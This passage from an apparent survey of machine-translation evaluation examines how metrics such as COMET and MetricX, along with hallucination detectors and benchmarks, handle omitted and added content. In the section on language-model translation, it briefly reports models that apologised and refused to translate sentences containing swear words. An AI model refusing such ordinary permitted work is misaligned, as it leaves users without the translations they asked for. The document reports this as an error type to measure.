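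MQM scores mix error types by construction, since the MQM weights deduct 5 points for either one major omission or five minor style errors. But a perfect MQM score still rules out omissions if the annotators found every error. A metric that predicted MQM scores exactly would give a lower score when a phrase was missing, even though it couldn't identify the error, so the important question is how much the score falls.

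An empty translation is the extreme case of under-translation. Zouhar and colleagues scored empty translations and the output of an online system from WMT 2023. In four translation directions, the reference-based COMET-22 gave the empty translations an average of 0.34 to 0.39, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 for the real ones. The scores of empty translations also varied with the source, although none of them conveys any meaning. Across eight directions, 21 of 12,861 real translations scored lower than an empty one. With CometKiwi, which uses no reference, 25 did, including eight of only 550 German–English segments.

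Zouhar and colleagues think that COMET's training data probably contained no empty translations, and they recommend setting the scores of empty translations to 0. Because an empty translation gets 0.35, a COMET score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the meaning was preserved.

*XQ-MEval* measured the fall in scores for smaller errors. GPT-4o inserted major errors into human translations of 102 English sentences, and native speakers discarded the unsuitable ones. About a quarter of the errors were omissions, another quarter were additions, and the rest were mistranslations and untranslated text. The team then combined up to five errors in one translation. The table gives average scores for translations with one, three and five errors, with COMET and xCOMET multiplied by 100.

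| English into | COMET-22 | xCOMET | MetricX-23 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 87.4 / 75.8 / 64.4 | 91.5 / 74.0 / 55.0 | 1.5 / 2.9 / 4.2 |
| Japanese | 92.6 / 85.2 / 77.1 | 81.1 / 49.8 / 31.9 | 1.9 / 3.9 / 6.0 |
| Lao | 88.2 / 79.1 / 71.2 | 63.7 / 36.1 / 21.0 | 3.5 / 7.2 / 10.2 |

Scores from every metric fell as translations contained more errors, but the starting score and the size of the fall depended on the language. Japanese translations with three major errors averaged 85.2 on COMET, close to the average for German translations with one. xCOMET scored German translations with four errors slightly higher (66.1) than Lao translations with one. A developer who accepts everything above a fixed score would therefore let through more errors in some languages than in others.

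MetricX-23 predicts MQM scores, so it should deduct 25 points for the five major errors. The German translations lost only 4.2 points on average, less than the 5 that MQM deducts for a single major error. One reason may be that the rest of each translation is identical to the reference, which is almost never true of real output.

Rescaling the scores for each language removes only part of the problem. When *XQ-MEval* ranked individual translations from all nine languages, the metrics' Kendall correlation with the number of errors was between 0.32 and 0.48 before rescaling and between 0.34 and 0.50 after. The paper doesn't report separate results for each error type, so a metric that responded strongly to mistranslations and weakly to omissions could produce the same figures.

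### Closeness in meaning

COMET's averaging step suggests why a missing phrase might hardly matter. Suppose a translation has n words and loses k of them. If h is the average vector of all n words and m is the average of the lost ones, the new average h′ differs from the old one by:

h′ − h = k / (n − k) × (h − m)

The complete German sentence has eight words, and omitting "nach der Landung" gives a factor of 3/5, or 0.6. In a 40-word sentence, omitting three words gives 3/37, or 0.08. The same omission therefore moves the average about one-seventh as much in the longer sentence. The formula is a simplification, because deleting a phrase also changes the vectors of the surrounding words.

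A small change in score can still be enough to tell an intact translation from one with an error. Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) tested this in *DEMETR* with 1,000 sentences that Google Translate had translated into English from ten languages. They corrected serious errors by hand and then altered each translation in one respect at a time. To create an omission, they removed one prepositional phrase, such as "in custody" from "She is in custody pending prosecution and trial". A metric passed if it gave the intact translation a strictly higher score, so guessing would succeed about 50% of the time.

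| Metric | Compares with | Phrase removed | Last word repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | source and reference | 95.5% | 99.1% |
| COMET-QE | source | 80.2% | 99.1% |
| Prism-QE | source | 92.6% | 98.9% |
| chrF | reference | 93.1% | 89.9% |
| BLEU | reference | 79.2% | 93.2% |
| TER | reference | 76.1% | 77.7% |

COMET usually penalized the missing phrase, so an omission can be detected even when the translation stays close in meaning. COMET-QE, which doesn't use a reference, failed in about one case in five. TER counts the edits needed to turn the translation into the reference. If the translation words a two-word phrase differently from the reference, replacing both words takes two edits, and inserting them when the phrase is missing also takes two. Both versions then get the same score, which counts as a failure.

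Some metrics may have succeeded by detecting awkward wording, which they could do without comparing the translation with anything. Without "in custody", the example becomes "She is pending prosecution and trial", which is odd English. Prism-QE scores a translation by the probability that a translation network gives it, and a gap in the middle of a sentence makes the following words less likely. Real omissions often leave a fluent sentence, as in translation A.

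*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) uses omissions of this more natural kind. It takes sentences from the FLORES collection and, following Vamvas and Sennrich's method, translates each one with and without one phrase. For an omission, the metric has to score the full translation above the shortened one. For an addition, *ACES* shortens the source and the reference, so the shortened translation is correct and the full one contains extra content.

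The study reports τ, which is the number of correct choices minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total. Ties count as wrong. The share of correct choices is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.8 means 90% of choices were correct. The table gives this share for several metrics, each tested on 999 omissions and 999 additions.

| Metric | Omissions | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 72% | 87% |
| BERTScore | 88% | 94% |
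| COMET-22 | 90% | 67% |
| COMET-QE | 70% | 23% |
| CometKiwi | 92% | 68% |
| MetricX, trained on direct assessment | 93% | 70% |
| MetricX, with MQM ratings added | 84% | 36% |
| Average of 24 metrics | 86% | 65% |

Learned metrics did well on omissions but much worse on additions. COMET-QE gave the translation with extra content the higher score in 77% of cases. BLEU did well on additions because the extra words match nothing in the shortened reference. However, the additions are somewhat artificial. A source with a phrase cut out can read awkwardly, and so can its translation, so the longer translation may score higher because it sounds better.

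Of the two metrics that use no reference, CometKiwi did better than COMET-QE on both error types. This fits the argument about closeness, because CometKiwi reads the source and the translation together and can compare individual words, while COMET-QE reduces them to separate vectors before comparing them. However, the two metrics also had different training data. Closeness also helps to explain why the average metric chose correctly in only 58% of cases when the incorrect translation used a vaguer word, such as "vehicle" for "car".

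In 2024, Moghe and colleagues added marked error positions to ACES and tested 50 metrics from the 2022 and 2023 WMT evaluations. Metrics built on large language models did not perform reliably, and metrics that mark error spans still needed considerable improvement.

### Few omissions in the ratings

Omissions and especially additions were rare among the errors that Freitag and colleagues' annotators marked. Direct assessment doesn't record error types, so a network trained on its ratings gets some examples of omissions but no information about why those segments received low ratings.

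A metric can detect omissions even when its training ratings contain few examples of them. Karpinska and colleagues found that COMET, which was trained on such ratings, passed the omission test in 95.5% of cases. Its underlying encoder already represents word meanings, so a missing phrase can lower the score without training on omissions specifically.

COMET's scores depend partly on which human-rated translations it was trained on. Zouhar and colleagues trained COMET several times on different parts of the human ratings and scored the same translations each time. With all the ratings, English–Chinese translations averaged 0.770. The average rose to 0.789 when the team removed the lowest-rated quarter of the English–Chinese examples from training, and fell to 0.751 when it removed the highest-rated quarter.

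Results for the two MetricX versions in ACES suggest that training on more detailed ratings doesn't necessarily help. Adding MQM ratings from 2020 to the training data lowered the success rate from 93% to 84% on omissions and from 70% to 36% on additions, and a larger model showed the same pattern. Amrhein and colleagues did not test why. One possible reason is that the human translations in the 2020 annotations scored better than the machine output despite losing more points for additions. If the training data included those human translations, the network could have learned that extra content often accompanies a good score.

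### Comparing differently worded translations

In both test sets, the two translations differ in only one phrase, and a metric can pass by scoring the one with the error very slightly lower. Developers usually have to compare translations from different systems, and these differ in many other ways.

Suppose an omission lowers a metric's score by d, and ordinary differences in wording shift the score of any translation up or down at random, with a standard deviation of σ. When the two translations share the rest of their wording, they also share the random shift, and the complete one scores higher whenever d is above zero. When the wordings are independent, the chance that the complete translation scores higher is:

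P = Φ( d / (σ × √2) )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the omission lowers the score by 0.03 and σ is 0.05, then P is Φ(0.42), or about 66%. A metric could therefore pass every test with a deleted phrase and still score the incomplete translation higher about a third of the time in practice. These values of d and σ are made up, but the calculation shows why 95.5% on DEMETR is an upper limit for the harder comparison, not an estimate of it.

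Wang and colleagues, who trained translation models to preserve more of the source, give a real example in which a German sentence asks readers to put only completely emptied containers into recycling. One translation left out both "only" and "completely", another left out just "completely", and a third conveyed everything.

| Translation | MetricX-24 (lower is better) | CometKiwi-XXL |
|---|---|---|
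| Please submit emptied containers for recycling. | 4.03 | 69.4 |
| Please only contribute emptied containers to recycling. | 5.25 | 45.5 |
| Please only submit completely emptied containers to recycling. | 3.39 | 76.7 |

Both metrics scored the complete translation highest, but they ranked the translation with two omissions above the one with a single omission. The awkward "contribute" probably lowered the latter's scores more than "only" raised them. xCOMET, which scored the same sentences without a reference, ranked them correctly, with 85.5 for two omissions, 88.0 for one and 89.5 for none. One example can't show how often such reversals occur.

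Different error types cause similar problems. To compare the effects of alterations, Karpinska and colleagues divided the fall in a metric's score by the fall for an empty translation:

z = (score of intact − score of altered) / (score of intact − score of empty)

If the intact translation scores 0.85, the altered one 0.82 and an empty one 0.35, z is 0.03 / 0.50, or 0.06. Adding one plausible word that changes the meaning, such as turning "Plants" into "Power plants", gave learned metrics an average z of only 0.03 to 0.12. Repeating the last word four times gave 0.09 to 0.72, although any reader can see and ignore that mistake. COMET, COMET-QE and BERTScore all had a higher z for the repetition. These metrics may therefore rank a translation with a false detail above one with a repeated word.

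### Partial omissions in real translations

Artificial examples don't show how metrics score omissions that translation systems actually make. Wang and colleagues tested this on HalOmi, a dataset in which annotators labelled each translation as having no omission, a partial one or a full one. They compared two quality estimation models, a word aligner and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which they prompted to estimate the percentage of the source that the translation conveys. The table gives average scores and Pearson correlations with the human labels.

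| Measure | No omission | Partial | Full | Correlation, all cases | Correlation, without partial cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XXL | 64.3 | 36.1 | 9.4 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| xCOMET | 79.5 | 52.9 | 16.1 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Word aligner | 69.3 | 51.2 | 25.6 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Gemini coverage estimate | 81.0 | 60.5 | 8.7 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

On average, both quality estimation models gave lower scores to translations with more missing content. But the scores did not rise steadily with Gemini's coverage estimates between 30 and 80, and some translations in that range scored high despite missing content. Wang and colleagues call this range the "Zone of Uncertainty" and conclude that quality estimation has a blind spot for partial errors.

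The correlations support a weaker conclusion. Including partial omissions lowered the correlation by 0.12 for CometKiwi-XXL and 0.11 for xCOMET, but also by 0.09 for the word aligner and 0.08 for Gemini. Partial omissions are harder for every method, so only a small part of the drop is specific to quality estimation. The Gemini estimates aren't a neutral reference either, because they come from a language model. HalOmi also contains many noisy texts and suspicious translations, so some of the low scores may reflect errors other than the omission.

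A low xCOMET score is a useful warning of missing content, but a high score is weaker evidence that a translation is complete, especially if the omission is small or the translation reads unusually well. This problem is greatest among strong systems, because most of their omissions are partial. In Wang and colleagues' tests on WMT data, about 6% to 7% of the translations from their original model fell between 30 and 80.

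### Training metrics on artificial omissions

Developers can address the shortage of examples by creating artificial ones. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) added such examples to the training data of MetricX-24, including translations that lack part of the content and fluent ones unrelated to the source. The new version did better than MetricX-23 on human MQM ratings and on an artificial test set. The team also made other changes, so the gain on human ratings can't be attributed to the artificial examples alone.

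The approach has the same weakness as detectors trained on artificial errors, which missed most real omissions in Vamvas and Sennrich's tests. A metric may learn to detect texts that stop early but not a missing "only". MetricX-24 made this kind of mistake in the recycling example.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the metric gives enough weight to completeness when a translation model learns from its scores. They trained the same model with different scores for ranking candidate translations and measured the share of source content preserved:

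| Score used for ranking | Source content preserved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 96.1% |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 97.0% |
| MetricX-24 | 97.4% |
| MetricX-24 with a separate completeness check | 97.7% |
| CometKiwi-XXL with a separate completeness check | 97.9% |

Used alone, MetricX-24 led to slightly more complete translations than CometKiwi-XXL, which is consistent with MetricX-24's training on omissions. Adding the team's completeness check helped both, but the differences are small.

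### Asking questions about the content

Another approach checks whether a reader could still learn the facts in the source. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) developed AskQE for people who have to decide whether to use a translation into a language they can't read. It works in four steps:

1. A language model identifies facts in the source and writes questions about them.
2. It answers the questions from the source.
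3. A program translates the translation back into the source language, and the language model answers the same questions from that version.
4. The program compares the two sets of answers.

For translation A, one question might be "When should passengers exit the plane?" The source contains the answer, "after landing", but the back-translation does not. This mismatch shows the user that something was omitted and what it was. The language model doesn't have to detect the gap unaided, because the question directs it to a particular fact.

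On biomedical translations with errors that annotators had marked, AskQE agreed better with human ratings than the other quality estimation metrics tested. Those ratings cover errors of every type, so the result doesn't show how well AskQE detects omissions in particular.

The design also detects omissions better than additions. Every question comes from the source, so none covers the rear door in translation B. Asking questions about the translation and looking for the answers in the source would cover additions too. Back-translation can cause false alarms, because the second system may itself drop a phrase. The method finds only what the questions cover, so a missing "few" or "at present" could easily go unnoticed.

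TREQA, by Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), applies the idea to whole paragraphs. A language model tries to answer questions about key information in the source or the reference, using each competing translation in turn. When ranking translations of literary texts, TREQA matched and sometimes beat the best existing metrics, although it was not trained to imitate human scores. The questions often concerned passages in which experts had marked errors. The focus on key information suits paragraphs, but minor omissions have little effect on the score.

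### Judges that name the error

A language model that lists errors by type gives the user more information than a single score. If the list contains no omissions, the user at least knows that omission was one of the error types the model could report. How useful this is depends on how many omissions the model finds, and the four models that Almaghout and colleagues tested agreed poorly with people on omissions.

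Scores based on a list of errors also differ between languages. *XQ-MEval* tested GEMBA-MQM on translations from English into Chinese, Spanish and Japanese with known numbers of errors, and the metric's scores varied considerably between the three languages.

One task in the 2025 WMT evaluation required participants to mark individual errors. The organisers concluded that accurate detection remained difficult and that systems struggled to balance precision and recall. This conclusion covers all error types together. The 2026 task has a separate field for omissions, so they can be scored separately.

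## How omission and addition relate to hallucination

Many lists of translation errors also include hallucination, which is translated content unrelated to the source. How much it overlaps with addition depends on the definition. It also overlaps with omission, because a translation about something else usually omits the source's content.

### Detached output and loops

*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) distinguishes two types of hallucination that occur on ordinary input. A detached hallucination is fluent but conveys nothing of the source. In one example, the English translation of a German sentence about how only intensive checks can detect something begins "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An oscillatory hallucination is an inadequate translation that repeats itself. In one example, a German sentence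 about the production of 30 million pizzas was translated as a sentence about the United States that contains "has been in" three times.

The scheme leaves out translations that are too short and copies of the source, both of which earlier work had counted as hallucinations. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) also separates incomplete translations from hallucinations. It does the same with wrong names, since a wrong name is a failed attempt to translate part of the source.

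They found that many fluent hallucinations keep some of the source's content, so they divided detached output by severity. A German sentence about expensive bus and underground tickets, "especially in Stockholm", became "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm". This is strongly rather than fully detached because it keeps the city. A sentence about moving into one's room and opening the windows became "The staff were very friendly and helpful", which is fully detached.

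Guerreiro and colleagues translated about 1.3 million sentences with a German–English neural network and selected 3,415 of the translations, most of which at least one detector had flagged as suspicious. Professional translators judged 2,048 of them correct and found less serious errors in 1,073. The other 294 were hallucinations, of which 118 were fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory.

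Even with these definitions, the counts vary. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) reports 323 hallucinations and 1,044 lesser errors for the same dataset. The total is the same as before, so 29 translations had moved from one class to the other. When Vasileva and Sim selected the three hallucination types from the published data, they got 380 examples. They disagree with some of the labels. One of the 380 is "Brussels" as the translation of "Juni in Brüssel aufgenommen" ("recorded in June in Brussels"), which is an omission and invents nothing.

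Training on incomplete sentence pairs can lead a network to omit phrases, and training on mismatched pairs can lead it to ignore the source entirely and hallucinate. Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 mismatched pairs to 160,000 good ones, training a separate network for each of several kinds of mismatch. They then tested the networks on a German sentence about an unpleasant situation to avoid in future. A network trained without mismatched pairs translated it correctly. Another, trained with the same 21 English sentences as "translations" of thousands of different German ones, wrote about a football player who had never experienced such a victory. A third, trained with a thousand different "translations" of each of 21 German sentences, produced repetitive output.

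Memorised sentences can also set off hallucinations. In another experiment, Raunak and colleagues put 30 common words, such as articles, one at a time in front of training sentences and translated the sentences again. Of the 100 sentences that the networks had memorised most strongly, 51 got an almost completely different translation with at least one of the words, compared with one of 100 other sentences.

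### When an addition is a hallucination

Under the link definition, a translation that is entirely a hallucination is also a full omission. None of its units links to the source, so the set of links L is empty and every source unit lacks a link. For example, "The staff were very friendly and helpful" adds a remark about the staff and omits the room, the windows and the view.

The reverse doesn't hold. An empty translation omits everything and invents nothing, and "Brussels" comes close to that.

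Partial hallucinations differ in whether the new content replaces source content. Translation B adds "durch die hintere Tür" to a complete translation, so it contains an addition but no omission. The sentence about the hotel in Stockholm omits the tickets and their price, so an omission detector could also find it. Hallucinations that only add content are harder to detect because they leave no source content untranslated.

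Not every addition is a hallucination. Vasileva and Sim give the example "Al's was around the corner", which a system translated into Italian with "il negozio di Al" ("Al's shop"). "Shop" has no counterpart in the source, but it follows from it. Another source sentence mentions "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation names North Korea. Vasileva and Sim class this as a small hallucination and warn that it could be politically sensitive. If the previous sentence named North Korea, though, the addition would be as well founded as "he" in a translation of "Llegó tarde" ("arrived late"), where Spanish leaves out the subject. An evaluator who sees only one sentence can't tell whether the context supports the addition.

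### Omission and addition in other generated text

The same kinds of error can occur whenever a program writes a text from an input. Huidrom and Belz (2023), in *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, compared 15 error classifications, of which ten were for machine translation, three for summarisation and two for turning data into text. They report almost complete agreement that content errors are omissions, additions or substitutions (something from the input rendered wrongly). This slightly overstates the agreement, because they added the heading "substitution" themselves to cover narrower names in the original classifications, such as mistranslation.

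Huidrom and Belz prefer the term "addition" to "hallucination", partly because psychologists use "hallucination" for a perception without a stimulus and the word has associations with mental illness. They also note that writers use "hallucination" for almost anything undesirable in generated text.

Their scheme records separately whether an error changes a name, a number or a negation, and how severe it is. This offers a way to resolve the dispute over a dropped "not", which MQM counts as a mistranslation. An annotator can mark it as both an omission and a change of negation, so it would appear in both counts.

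Summarisation differs from translation because a summary should leave things out. Let K be the set of source units that the output ought to convey. Omissions are then:

omissions = { s in K : there is no t in T with (s, t) in L }

For a translation, K (the content the output must keep) is normally the whole source, apart from what the brief allows the translator to drop. For a summary, somebody has to choose K. Suppose a report says that a plane landed in Oslo, that all 140 passengers were unhurt and that the crew served coffee. A summary can leave out the coffee, but whether it can leave out the number of passengers depends on the reader. Additions can be identified without choosing K. A summary that mentions a fire is wrong because the report doesn't mention one.

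Methods for finding omissions in translations don't carry over directly to summarization. The deletion test checks whether the output fits the source better after part of the source is removed. A good summary would fit its source better without the minor details it leaves out, so the test would flag everything the summary rightly omits.

Researchers on summarisation often study unsupported content without also studying omission. Huidrom and Belz describe a 2022 study by Tang and colleagues that merged nine classifications of factual errors in summaries. The merged scheme sorts errors by whether they misrepresent words from the source or introduce new ones, and by whether they concern a noun phrase or a predicate. It does not cover missing content, so a one-sentence summary of a long report would have no errors if that sentence were true to the report. Deciding whether the summary is good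 requires a separate judgement of which content is important.

### How HalOmi separates the errors

HalOmi, the benchmark that Dale and colleagues built in 2023, labels hallucinations and omissions separately, at both the sentence and word level. It covers 18 translation directions. Ten are between English and a language with plenty of training data (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian or Spanish), and six are between English and a language with little (Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba). The last two are between Spanish and Yoruba, which the translation network was trained on only in pairs with English.

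A translated word counts as hallucinated if it corresponds to nothing in the source. To separate this from mistranslation, the annotators ask three questions about a source word and a suspicious translated word:

1. Do they belong to a common category of meaning?
2. Is there a semantic connection between them?
3. Can the annotator think of a reasonable theory of how one led to the other?

If every answer is no, the word is a hallucination. Under this rule, "Jerry" in place of "Mike" is a mistranslation, since both are men's names, although Zhou and colleagues had counted it as a hallucination. The answer to the third question depends heavily on the annotator's imagination. "After the meal" for "after landing" would probably get a yes, because both are events on a flight.

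Severity depends on the number of words affected. An error of one or two words is "word-level", one of at least three words is "partial", and one that affects all but one or two words is "full". A dropped "not" is therefore in the mildest class. In one English–Spanish example, annotators marked "de Representantes" as hallucinated in the translation of "Speaker of the House". Those words are part of the full Spanish name of the House of Representatives, so adding them is the kind of explanation that Vasileva and Sim praise.

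Annotators can mark a source phrase as omitted without marking its mistranslation as hallucinated. In one example, an English sentence says that a player had two goals and two assists in Washington's 5–3 win over the Atlanta Thrashers. The Chinese translation says that he won two awards in the Atlanta game but didn't receive any awards. Annotators marked only the contradictory ending as hallucinated, yet they marked "2 goals and 2 assists" as omitted. They therefore treated the phrase about two awards as an attempt at translation when labelling hallucinations but not when labelling omissions.

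Two professional translators worked on each language, one annotating and the other reviewing. They first had to pass a 15-item test containing nine hallucinations, five mistranslations and one incomprehensible sentence. None of the items was chosen specifically as an omission, so the test probably measured how well they recognised hallucinations better than how well they recognised omissions. They discarded garbled translations and translations in the wrong language.

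The HalOmi sample favours suspicious translations, and Dale and colleagues chose only about a quarter of it at random. They also used the smallest version of NLLB-200, which they expected to make the most errors. But they blocked it from repeating any sequence of four words, so HalOmi can contain few of the loops that made up 86 of the 294 German–English hallucinations.

With this selection, at least 3% of the translations in every direction contain a hallucination, and at least 1% are full hallucinations. At least 17% contain an omission, and at least 5% are full omissions. Hallucinations were more common in languages with little training data. For the other languages, they were more common in translations into English than in translations from English.

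Most full hallucinations were also full omissions, as expected from the link definition. Small exceptions are possible because a translation can count as a full hallucination even if one or two of its words match the source. If a system translated "Bye" as "Goodbye, and thank you for staying at our hotel", almost every word would be hallucinated but nothing would be missing. Dale and colleagues add that most full omissions were also full hallucinations, but this is unlikely to hold for every translation direction. Where only about 1% of translations are full hallucinations and at least 5% are full omissions, most full omissions must be something else, such as fragments like "Brussels".

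### Detectors for each error

One of several kinds of detector that Dale and colleagues tested is the average log-probability per word that the network gave its own translation. Guerreiro and colleagues had found it the best reference-free detector of German–English hallucinations, level with COMET, a metric that uses a reference. It assumes that the network gives hallucinations low probability. This assumption is weaker for omissions, because a translation that leaves out content can still be highly probable.

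Another method, ALTI, estimates how much each source word contributed to each translated word, as opposed to the words the network had already written. Let c(i, j) be the contribution of source word j to translated word i, with n translated words and m source words. Dale and colleagues averaged these contributions in two directions. Taken literally, their description gives:

ALTI = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j)

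ALTIᵀ = (1/m) × Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j)

ALTI is the average contribution a translated word received from the source, and ALTIᵀ is the average contribution a source word made to the translation. In the next table, each German word with an English counterpart gets 0.7 from the source, and each German word without one gets 0.3. These numbers are made up, and for simplicity "Sie" and "der" count as having counterparts.

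| Translation of "Please exit the plane after landing" | ALTI | ALTIᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| A: "after landing" missing | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| B: "through the rear door" added | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| "Das Personal war sehr freundlich." ("The staff were very friendly.") | 0.30 | 0.25 |

ALTI drops when a translation contains additions or hallucinations, but it can't detect omissions, because the words that remain still depend on the source. ALTIᵀ does drop when there is an omission. The formulas show that ALTIᵀ is ALTI multiplied by n/m, the ratio of translation length to source length. Published examples fit this. In one, the Spanish translation of a text about a pharaoh's tomb lacked the second of two sentences and was about half as long as the source. ALTI was 0.56 and ALTIᵀ was 0.29. Some of ALTIᵀ's success may therefore come from recognising short translations, and it could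 miss an omission if the translation also contained an addition of the same length.

Other detectors, such as the metric COMET-QE, don't need access to the translation network. LaBSE and LASER turn each sentence into a single vector and compare the two vectors. XNLI uses a network trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, and applies it in both directions. BLASER 2.0-QE also starts from sentence vectors, but its developers trained it further to predict how similar people would judge two sentences to be. Attn-OT instead measures how far the attention weights for a translation differ from those in a large collection of good translations.

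The scores in the next table are a version of ROC AUC that also measures whether a detector ranks severe errors above mild ones. The omission test excluded every translation with a hallucination so that detectors couldn't score well by finding them. The last two columns show scores for detecting either error.

| Detector | Hallucinations | Omissions | Either, high-resource languages | Either, low-resource languages |
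|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| ALTI | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| ALTIᵀ | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Attn-OT | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| LASER | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| XNLI | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| COMET-QE | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The best detectors of hallucinations were poor at finding omissions, and vice versa. Log-probability was the most stable method for hallucinations across the 18 translation directions. ALTIᵀ was the best for omissions, and ALTI was no better than guessing. The word aligner OTTAWA did equally well on both errors, so a single method can handle both.

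Except for BLASER, detectors that use only the source and translation lost much of their accuracy on Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. XNLI fell from 0.79 to 0.52, which is close to guessing, probably because it was trained on too little text in these languages. BLASER scored 0.85 for high-resource languages and 0.79 for low-resource ones, but between Yoruba and Spanish it reached only 0.61 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. The accuracy of log-probability hardly changed.

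Several of these results contradict earlier findings for German–English alone, where LaBSE, ALTI and Attn-OT did better than log-probability at finding hallucinations. Attention in particular proved unreliable. Dale and colleagues found that about 75% of the attention in most parts of the NLLB network went to the end-of-source marker, and leaving that marker out didn't help much.

The selection of sentences may have given BLASER and ALTIᵀ an advantage in the comparison. Dale and colleagues used log-probability, ALTI, LaBSE, LASER, XNLI and COMET-QE to find suspicious translations, so the sample contains the worst false alarms of these six detectors but not those of BLASER or ALTIᵀ.

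The ranking also changed when Dale and colleagues created artificial errors by reducing the source's influence inside the network to 0.3 of its normal strength. On these errors, ALTI beat log-probability at detecting hallucinations, by 0.83 to 0.72, and XNLI beat ALTIᵀ at detecting omissions, by 0.69 to 0.62, so a developer who chose detectors using the artificial data would have picked the wrong one for each type of error.

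### Hallucination in translations by language models

HalOmi's translations come from one network built for translation. Language models fail in other ways because they treat translation as an instruction. Vasileva and Sim collected examples in which a model apologised and refused to translate a sentence containing swear words. Under the link definition, a refusal is both a full omission and a full hallucination. Other models translated everything but began with "Sure! Here is a possible translation in Italian:", which is an addition with no omission.

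The size of the added text largely determines whether a program can find it. Vasileva and Sim trained a quality estimation model on artificial examples of added content. On 2024 WMT data, it found 80% of the labelled cases, most of which were refusals or comments. In a set with small, plausible additions, it found about 4 of 22 and raised no false alarms. Their alignment program found more of these additions but raised many false alarms.

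*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) could not test ChatGPT for detached hallucinations, because outsiders cannot access its internal computations. A language model can instead serve as the detector, an approach that *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* (2024) tested on 16 translation directions. According to Vasileva and Sim, language models did better than BLASER on high-resource languages and about as well on low-resource ones.

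Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* that the older benchmarks are out of date because leading language models no longer hallucinate on them. For their own benchmark, HalloMTBench, they define a hallucination as any output that departs from the constraints set by the instruction or the source. Read literally, this definition would include omissions, but none of the benchmark's four types of hallucination covers them. The types are untranslated text and output in the wrong language, which depart from the instruction, and invented content and repetition, which depart from the source. In one example of invented content, "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" became a Chinese sentence in which the speaker bought the box on Tmall, an online shop.

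Whether an error counts as a hallucination thus varies between datasets. The next table applies the definitions as they are written.

| Error | Guerreiro and colleagues | HalOmi | HalloMTBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the whole translation is unrelated | yes | yes | yes |
| Two words add an invented fact | no | yes | yes |
| Two words add a helpful explanation | no | yes | no |
| A wrong name replaces the right one | no | no | no |
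| A phrase is missing | no | no | no |

To build HalloMTBench, Wu and colleagues had four language models translate 4.07 million English sentences into 11 languages. A panel of three other models flagged possible hallucinations. Five linguists checked these and confirmed 5,435, or about one in every 3,000 of the roughly 16 million translations. The true rate may be higher, since nobody checked the translations the panel did not flag. Hallucinations were most common in texts of under 50 characters, at about 0.24%, and least common in texts of 100 to 499 characters.

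The types of hallucination differed greatly between models. Invented content made up 68.8% of Qwen3-Max's hallucinations, while 69.2% of GPT-4o-mini's were in the wrong language, which is not a coverage error. A model's hallucination rate on this benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how often it adds content.

Wu and colleagues then had 17 models from 2024 and 2025 translate the sentences behind the 5,435 cases. The lowest hallucination rates were 33.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 33.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33.6% for GPT-4o. The highest was 84.0%, for Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model. These rates are hundreds of times higher than in the original corpus because every sentence had already caused at least one model to hallucinate. The ranking is open to doubt because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were on the panel that judged the translations, including their own.

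The panel agreed with the linguists on 93.7% of the cases of invented content and on nearly all the other cases. But the panel had flagged all of these cases itself, so the figures don't show how many hallucinations it missed.

Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HAT*, avoid this circularity by using people throughout. Professional translators marked the hallucinated stretches in 350,959 translations, about 8,000 to 10,000 for each of 38 language pairs, compared with fewer than 200 for each direction in HalOmi. HAT describes hallucinations as output that may be fluent but is unfaithful to the source, a definition broad enough to include a small addition.

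Developers can also train models to avoid these errors. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) describes further training of ALMA-7B-R, a language model specialised in translation, on pairs of preferred and hallucinated translations. This training lowered the hallucination rate by an average of 96% in translation from English into five languages, and by 89% for three languages that were not in the new training data. Overall translation quality stayed the same. But a lower hallucination rate doesn't imply fewer omissions, since a model can avoid inventing content by writing less.

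## Missing passages in long documents

A system that translates sentence by sentence can lose a phrase or, at worst, one sentence at a time. A language model that translates a chapter in one pass can skip a paragraph or stop halfway, and the translation may still read well. It can also split a long sentence or merge two short ones, so the fifth sentence of the translation may not match the fifth sentence of the source.

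Missing passages in long documents are a problem for automatic metrics, which usually expect matched pairs of sentences and accept little text at once. In *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) report that COMET accepts at most 512 tokens each for the source, translation and reference, and MetricX at most 1,536 tokens in total. By comparison, Qwen2.5, a language model from 2024, can accept 131,072 tokens and generate 8,192.

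Some passages go missing for technical reasons. Providers limit the length of a response, and *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* describes responses that end without a connection error even though most of the text is missing. A program that checks only whether the request succeeded would accept these incomplete responses.

### Output shorter than the reference

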